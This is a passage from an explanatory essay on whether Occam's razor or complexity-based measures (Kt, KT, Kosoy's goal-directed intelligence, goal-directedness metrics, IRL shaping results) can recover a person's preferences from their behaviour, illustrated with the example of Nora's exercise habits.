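Kokotajlo also argued that the paper proves too much. Let E be everything that ever happens in the universe. Physicists explain E with initial conditions and laws that turn them into later events, much as a planner turns a reward function into a policy. One could instead start from a void and posit a single law that E happens, or take E itself as the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Both explanations are at most slightly more complex than the simplest one, because each can use the simplest one to generate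 E. The true laws and conditions are also complicated, they contain information that E does not, and physicists are still looking for them. If the paper's reasoning works, Occam's razor should fail in physics too.

Armstrong answered that physicists want to predict what happens, which corresponds to working out Nora's policy, and that splitting the policy into wants and rationality is a further step. Physicists with unlimited data and reasoning power could finish their work, but an observer who knew everything about Nora's behaviour would still have to decide what she wants. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he contrasts his aim with that of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. Armstrong wants to identify preferences so that someone can satisfy them, and good predictions don't guarantee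 that.

His *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates the difference with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts they will move. No observation could favour general relativity over the angels. This does no harm in physics, since both theories give the same predictions. Two accounts of what a person wants can also agree on every prediction, but a machine that acted on the wrong one might do something terrible.

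Kokotajlo replied that, besides making predictions, physicists want to know what would have happened if things had been different. To work that out, they change the initial conditions and apply the same laws. If the only law is that E happens, changing the conditions makes no difference. His example is that posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would then have been perfectly safe.

Rice suggested that one could answer such questions without separating laws from conditions, by showing a good predictor everything observed so far, followed by a video of someone posting the codes, and asking it what comes next. Another commenter pointed out a more basic difference: an observer sees Nora's planner act on only one reward function, whereas the laws of physics operate at every moment, so the history of the universe contains countless examples of the same laws acting on different conditions.

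This difference is a good reason to expect simplicity to work better in physics, where short, repeatedly applied laws can replace an enormous list of events. But it appears in none of the paper's three arguments. The analogy is therefore a successful criticism of those arguments, but it gives little support to the Occam sufficiency hypothesis. Shah took a similar view. He thought a search guided only by complexity and accuracy would probably fail to find usable laws too, but he would be "astonished" if people really had a reward function in their heads that drove their behavior.

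### A theory and its opposite

Kokotajlo made the same point about the negated pair, arguing that if Occam's razor can't distinguish (p, R) from (−p, −R), then it can't distinguish a theory in any field from a version with its parts inverted so that the changes cancel out. Occam's razor would then be useless everywhere, which it plainly isn't. Armstrong concluded instead that since Occam's razor works elsewhere, preferences must be different.

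Neither conclusion quite follows. A simplicity prior can't separate a theory from its inverted twin by much in any field, since a short program converts one into the other. This rarely matters in physics, for the same reason that the angels don't, but it matters a great deal for Nora. The failure is general, but its consequences are unusually serious for preferences. When Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP (2020), Shah agreed that, without further assumptions, one cannot tell a perfectly optimal agent from one that does exactly the worst thing according to the opposite reward function.

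In 2019, Shah raised a broader version of the worry. Suppose that N pairs, with N much larger than 1, have about the same complexity as the correct one. If being correct is unrelated to being simplest, the chance that the correct pair is also the simplest is about 1/N. Shah was somewhat drawn to the idea that truth and simplicity coincide for the laws of physics, given infinite data, but thought it "flatly false" for wants and planners.

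Kokotajlo replied that theories can be similarly complex without being equally complex. Adding a small, pointless twist to a theory T gives a similarly complex theory T*, but a search for the simplest theory won't select T*, because T* is T with something added. This is a good answer where the rivals are copies of the intended pair with extra parts, as many of the N will be. It doesn't help with rivals that aren't built from the intended pair. It also fails for the negated pair, since negating that pair gives back the intended one, and which of the two counts as the original depends on the reference language. For the remaining rivals, 1/N is the right estimate only if simplicity is no guide to the truth about people, which is the point in dispute.

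### What people say about themselves

Rice then proposed instead that an explanation of Nora should have to fit everything we observe, including what she says. People say that a more rational version of themselves would be at the gym instead of watching television, and they deny having empty reward functions. Rice thought that such statements were evidence about the decomposition itself and seemed to rule out the degenerate pairs, at least in familiar situations. We have no comparable self-reports for the laws of physics. The method might still fail for a mind picked at random from all possible minds, but for an alien from our own universe, one could also use facts about how it probably evolved.

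Armstrong replied that a statement is just another act until someone interprets it, which means deciding whether the speaker is telling the truth and how we know. Even sensory data have this problem, since they are mainly facts about a brain that happen to correlate with the outside world. He had written a research agenda on how to use evidence of this kind, and he thought that connecting it with what a person wants always required some assumptions.

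Armstrong is right about the logic. The policy already includes everything Nora would say. The greedy pair gives her a point for saying that she ought to exercise, just as it gives her a point for turning on the television, so it fits her words perfectly. Her words count against that pair only if we assume that people are usually sincere and fairly well informed about their own wants. Most people would grant that assumption, but it is a normative one that goes beyond simplicity.

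Nora's words may still help Kokotajlo's hypothesis in another way. If she complains about her evenings, buys running shoes, sets alarms and feels pleased on Saturdays, a single desire to exercise accounts for many entries in her policy. The more of her life the policy covers, the more likely its shortest program is to contain something like that desire. Kokotajlo liked Rice's proposal and agreed that it marked a real difference between preferences and physics, but he still thought the paper had done little to rule out the intended pair as the simplest explanation.

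## Priors and measures proposed to get round the constant

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run and how well a person's behaviour serves the reward function they supposedly have. Several people have proposed counting one or both. If the intended planner-reward pair then scored better than the degenerate pairs by thousands of bits, nobody would need to know exactly how large the constant is.

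### Charging for running time

Armstrong and Mindermann considered running time in an appendix because the greedy pair looks slow. To choose between television and exercise on a weekday evening, the greedy planner scores each option with R_π, which runs π each time to check what Nora would do. With a million possible actions, every choice takes a million runs of π.

They define two measures that charge for this. Let l(p) and l(R) be the lengths of programs for the planner and the reward function, and t the time the two take to run together. Then

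Kt(p, R) = min [l(p) + l(R) + log t]

KT(p, R) = min [l(p) + l(R) + t],

where the minimum is over all programs for p and R. Taking the logarithm to base 2, doubling the running time costs one bit under Kt, whereas under KT every single step costs one bit.

Applying both measures together does not rule out the indifferent pair. Its planner does not use the reward function, so it takes about as long to run as π.

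Proposition 10 extends the result to the greedy and anti-greedy pairs only if planners may read the source code of the reward function. Such a planner first checks whether the code has the form "run π and give 1 for a match". If so, it runs π once and takes the action π prescribes. Otherwise it searches through the actions as usual. It always makes the same choices as the greedy planner, but on R_π it takes hardly longer to run than π.

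Reading the code matters far more under KT than under Kt. A million runs instead of one add only 20 bits to Kt, so even the ordinary greedy pair still has a low Kt. The same million runs multiply the time term in KT by a million, which would rule out the greedy pair in practice, but the indifferent pair would remain.

Kokotajlo accepted that the argument carries over to these priors if it works at all. As before, he doubted only claim 2, because the intended pair might be the simplest way to generate the policy once running time counts. He also thought that a prior of this kind suited a finite mind better than program length alone. It might, for example, exclude his program that simulates a universe until someone writes out the policy in flaming letters. KT would certainly penalise that program, but Kt might not penalise it enough to matter, since a simulation of 10¹⁰⁰ steps adds only 332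 bits under Kt, which is small compared with a policy of a million bits. Shah felt no better about a speed prior than about the usual one.

Limiting the complexity of only one half of the pair doesn't help either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the two halves should be about equally complex, which would exclude both pairs. But one could still meet that requirement by using the indifferent pair for Nora's weekday evenings, when she would want nothing, and the greedy pair for her Saturdays, when she would want exactly what she does, and then shifting the boundary between the two explanations until the halves were about equally complex.

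### A simple reward function and an effective planner

A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* proposed requiring a simple reward function and a planner that achieves it effectively. The greedy pair fails the first requirement because its reward function, R_π, contains the whole policy. The indifferent pair fails the second because no planner can be effective at achieving a reward that is zero for everything. The negated pair also fails the second if Nora's behaviour serves her intended reward function well, because the same behaviour then serves the opposite one badly.

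The commenter soon noticed that the rule tends to pick out simple things people bring about while pursuing their goals, rather than the goals themselves. The commenter's example was maximising entropy. People are extremely effective at turning fuel and food into waste heat, and "more entropy" is a short description, but hardly anyone wants it for its own sake.

Shah replied that we would have to know that such assumptions are always correct, and that there are enough of them to find the right pair. He expected any precise definition of "effective" to be wrong in some cases. Suppose that, for reasons nobody understands, human actions make a dystopia more likely than random actions would. A machine that assumed people were better than random at getting what they want would have to infer that they wanted the dystopia.

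Another commenter objected that needing assumptions is no great obstacle if plenty of natural ones are available. Armstrong answered that nobody had specified them in enough detail to make the method work. He granted that a few words can exclude the standard bad pairs. "Humans have preferences and are not always rational or always anti-rational" removes the three degenerate pairs, and "this apparent preference is genuine" removes the negated pair. But many of the remaining reward functions are simpler than the intended one, and each exclusion adds information, so he thought excluding them all would amount to writing in the answer by hand.

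Armstrong asked for explicit constraints, and his critic proposed scoring each pair of planner and reward function on four criteria. A pair scores higher if it predicts what people do, and if the reward function alone assigns high reward to their actions. It scores lower if the planner or the reward function is complex. The critic wanted large weights on prediction and the complexity of the reward function, and small weights on the other two criteria.

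With those weights the indifferent pair scores very well, because it predicts everything, incurs no penalty for its reward function, and incurs a penalty for its planner only at the low rate. The intended pair can beat it only by scoring enough on the second part, which has a small weight. Raising that weight helps the greedy pair, whose reward function assigns the maximum reward to everything Nora does. A setting in between may favour the intended pair, but finding it would require knowing what Nora wants. Armstrong's complaint about writing in the answer by hand seems fair here, though it doesn't show that every general rule would need so much adjustment.

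### Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, combined two requirements, a simple goal and effective pursuit of it, into a single number. She started from the fact that description complexity is defined only up to a constant. A sharp distinction between agents with goals and agents without them therefore requires a gap that can grow without limit, so that the constant eventually becomes negligible.

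Program length alone doesn't obviously provide a way round the constant. Suppose U is a goal and ζ is a set of beliefs about the world. "Follow the best policy for U, given ζ" is a short instruction, so if a program can carry it out, that policy is at most a constant more complex than U and ζ together. But carrying it out may take an enormous amount of computation, as playing perfect chess would, even though the rules of chess fit on a page.

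Kosoy therefore uses a cost, C, that combines the length of a program with the time and memory needed to prepare and run the result. She takes the logarithm of the times, so that a brute-force search over n bits costs about as much as writing those n bits into the program. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ such that

C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g

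for every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, that is, whenever E_ζπ′[U] ≥ E_ζπ[U].

- U scores whole histories by adding up rewards, with later rewards counting for less. C(U) is the cost of specifying it.
- ζ represents what the agent believes about its environment, and E_ζπ[U] is the score that π can expect if those beliefs are right.
- ζ₀ is a standard simplicity prior over environments, and D(ζ₀‖ζ), a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a charge in bits for beliefs that depart from it.
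- C(π′) is the cost of a rival policy. The cheapest rival that matches π sets the value of g for a given U and ζ.

If matching an agent's performance takes at least 10,000 bits, and a simple goal and its prior take 500 together, then g is 9,500. If the goal is instead a reward function that merely copies the policy, matching the agent still takes about 10,000 bits, but so does describing the reward function, so g is close to zero. The agent's intelligence is defined as the highest g over all choices of U and ζ, so it is at least 9,500.

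One commenter objected that a short piece of code can turn any policy into a reward function for following that policy, so the policy could never be much more complex than the reward function. Kosoy replied that this is true of a reward function built this way, which is why her measure rules it out. Other reward functions can be far simpler than the policies that pursue them.

The zero reward also scores badly, because every policy does equally well on it, including one that does nothing. The opposite of the 500-bit goal scores badly too, because an agent that is very good at achieving U is very bad at achieving −U. Some trivial policy will usually achieve −U better, which leaves g at or below roughly zero. This measure can separate a goal from its opposite by nearly 10,000 bits, whereas program length separated the intended and negated pairs by a handful.

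As with Kolmogorov complexity, changing the reference language moves each of the three costs by at most a fixed amount. Even a translation that slows all programs by a fixed factor adds only a fixed number of bits, because of the logarithm. If each cost can move by 300 bits, a g of 9,500 stays between 8,600 and 10,400 and a g of zero stays between −900 and 900, so the two remain far apart in either language. A g of 500, however, might be entirely an effect of the language. Kosoy calls an agent perfectly goal-directed when g is infinite, and an infinite g stays infinite under any change of language.

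Kosoy intended the penalty on beliefs to stop anyone hiding the policy π in the prior, for instance by supposing that the agent expects disaster if it ever departs from π. The penalty as written may not prevent this, because the divergence D(ζ₀‖ζ) is at most one bit for a prior ζ that gives half its weight to ζ₀ and half to a world that punishes every departure from π. Reversing the order of ζ₀ and ζ would make the penalty for such a prior include much of the description length of π, which seems closer to what the definition needs.

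Kosoy later noticed that a version with plain Kolmogorov complexity also works, because ζ₀ is uncomputable and no program can find the best policy exactly. A commenter on her *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* pointed out that a short program could be a formidable agent if it searched through plans for an absurdly long time, yet this version would give it a low score because a short program is enough to match it. Kosoy agreed, and said that she regarded this version as a toy model and expected a realistic one to penalize computation.

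### The conjecture against Armstrong's thesis

Kosoy presented one of her conjectures as opposed to Armstrong's thesis that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences. Informally, the conjecture is that intelligent agents have well-defined beliefs and goals. Formally, it is that for any goal U and prior ζ of finite cost, and any small margin ε, there is an intelligence level g with the following property. If a policy has intelligence of at least g with respect to U and ζ, and also with respect to a second goal and prior, then the best policy for the second pair scores within ε of the best possible score on U.

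Picking the wrong goal would therefore do almost no harm, as long as that goal also explained the agent's behaviour as highly intelligent. This would be a strong answer to the greedy and negated pairs, which don't explain the behaviour that way.

A critic in the thread replied that the conjecture wouldn't let anyone infer U, since two different utility functions can have the same best policy. The critic also said the impossibility result was not really Armstrong's, because it was well known in economics and philosophy. Kosoy answered that the aim was to produce behaviour that served the unknown U, whether or not anyone could identify it. If the observed policy is already the best one, copying it is enough. She hoped to extend this to agents that do as well as their limited computing power allows, so that a machine with more power could do better on their behalf.

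In the same reply, Kosoy said she thought her formal statement was false, though another version might be true. Later, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she still disagreed with Armstrong and Mindermann and conjectured that an agent's utility function is close to unique. A reader asked whether one could change the utility function in a state the agent never reaches, for example by valuing a strange Go position at −1.01 instead of −1. Kosoy conceded that the conjecture was "obviously false" as stated and suggested ways to repair it.

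The counterexample does not seem fatal. If Nora would never rob a bank, her behaviour can't show how she would rank the possible outcomes of a robbery, but a machine that never robs one either doesn't need that ranking. However, a machine with more options than Nora could reach situations that she never does, and those are the situations in which a reward function was supposed to be more useful than a record of her habits.

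### Does success show what someone wants?

Kosoy's measure has no separate planner. It rates how well the behaviour serves a goal, and a high rating counts as evidence that the agent has that goal. Treating it as evidence is a normative assumption by the definition used so far. Neither behaviour nor simplicity can separate the intended pair from the negated one, so only the assumption that people tend to succeed separates them.

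The assumption is at least very general. It includes nothing about human biases and would apply equally to an octopus or a chess program, so it is much closer to the original hope for Occam's razor than a list of judgements about sandwiches and knives. Most people would probably accept it as a rough rule.

But people also want things they are bad at getting. Someone may want to stop smoking but smoke every day. "Never light a cigarette" is a short policy that would serve this goal better than the smoker does, so that goal gets no credit under g. The same happens with Nora in her two situations, because "always exercise" is shorter than her routine and serves the goal of exercising better. A utility function that covered the rest of her life, with exercise as one item, might still have a high g, but mostly because of the things she does well, and the planner was meant to explain the things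 she does badly.

A possible reply comes from Kosoy, who doubts much of the research on irrationality. She argues that when people learn about their irrational behaviour, they recognise it as irrational and change it, unless the error is too small to bother with. A complete policy would include those corrections. If Nora started going to the gym in the mornings after reading about willpower, that would be evidence that exercise was one of her goals. The argument wouldn't help identify the goals of a smoker who has read everything and still smokes.

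The post *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes a related measure, the complexity of an agent's behaviour minus that of the simplest utility function for which the behaviour is optimal. A reward of zero would make any behaviour optimal, so the utility function's complexity also includes the number of bits needed to pick out the actual behaviour from the others that are equally optimal. The margin is enormous for a paperclip maximiser and almost zero for a pocket calculator. The post puts humans in between, because even the simplest utility function may not describe us much more briefly than a collection of evolved habits does. If the margin for a person is only a few hundred bits, the choice of language could again determine which description is shorter.

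### Measures that don't count program length

One can avoid the constant by not measuring program length. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much better one can predict an agent's choices by supposing that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19, and if it always does, it scores 0.69, the maximum.

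A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the same utility function, because the measure allows for agents that minimise their utility. The cheese-loving and cheese-hating utility functions therefore get the same score, whatever the mouse does. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative when an agent does worse than random, but they leave this out for simplicity. The sign would distinguish a goal from its opposite, but only by adding the same assumption about success that Kosoy makes.

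Their measure must also exclude utility functions that reward the agent for doing whatever it does, which would give any deterministic policy the maximum score. They do this by leaving the agent's own actions out of the variables the utility function may depend on. The mouse's utility can depend on whether it gets the cheese, but not on whether it turned left. However, a person must choose the variables, and a bad choice can hide a goal completely. For example, Nora won't appear to be pursuing fitness if nobody includes it among the variables.

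Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from difficulties like this that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. They ask how one could distinguish a goal, such as winning a tennis match, from a slightly more detailed version of it, such as winning by a certain margin. This is also a problem for measures based on program length, because one extra condition might add only ten or twenty bits to a goal, which is well below any plausible constant.

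More recent evaluations of language models mostly fix the goal beforehand. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance on a set task with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, 0 means no better than random, and a negative score indicates "anti-goal-directedness". *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's moves across a grid with the best route to a known destination, and finds that the moves get worse as the grid grows and fills with obstacles. These comparisons separate trying from ability quite neatly, but only because the researchers had already chosen the model's goal.

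### What behaviour reveals once the planner is known

Recent theory shows how much easier the problem becomes if one assumes a planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) takes an agent that usually picks better actions over worse ones, with a known amount of randomness. Even with unlimited data, its behaviour determines the reward function only up to "shaping", which means adding

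Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)],

where Φ assigns a number to each situation, s is the present situation, s′ is the next one, and β is the discount on the future. It is like paying Nora a bonus for being at the gym while deducting its discounted value from her reward for whatever brought her there. Her best course of action stays the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of situations and actions, with a further exception for rewards attached to things that never happen.

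This remaining ambiguity is much milder than Armstrong and Mindermann's. Shaping can't turn a love of exercise into a hatred of it as long as the agent's surroundings stay the same, but in new surroundings the added terms might no longer cancel out. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that what one learns from observing the agent in sufficiently different environments will carry over to new ones, even if the reward function remains partly unknown.

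Beliefs also make preferences harder to infer. Nora might skip the gym on weekdays because she wrongly thinks it closes at six. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much of an agent's picture of the world its behaviour leaves undetermined, and what the agent might therefore do when circumstances change. The results on shaping assume that the observer already knows how the agent turns its wants into actions, so they do not address this problem or the larger one.
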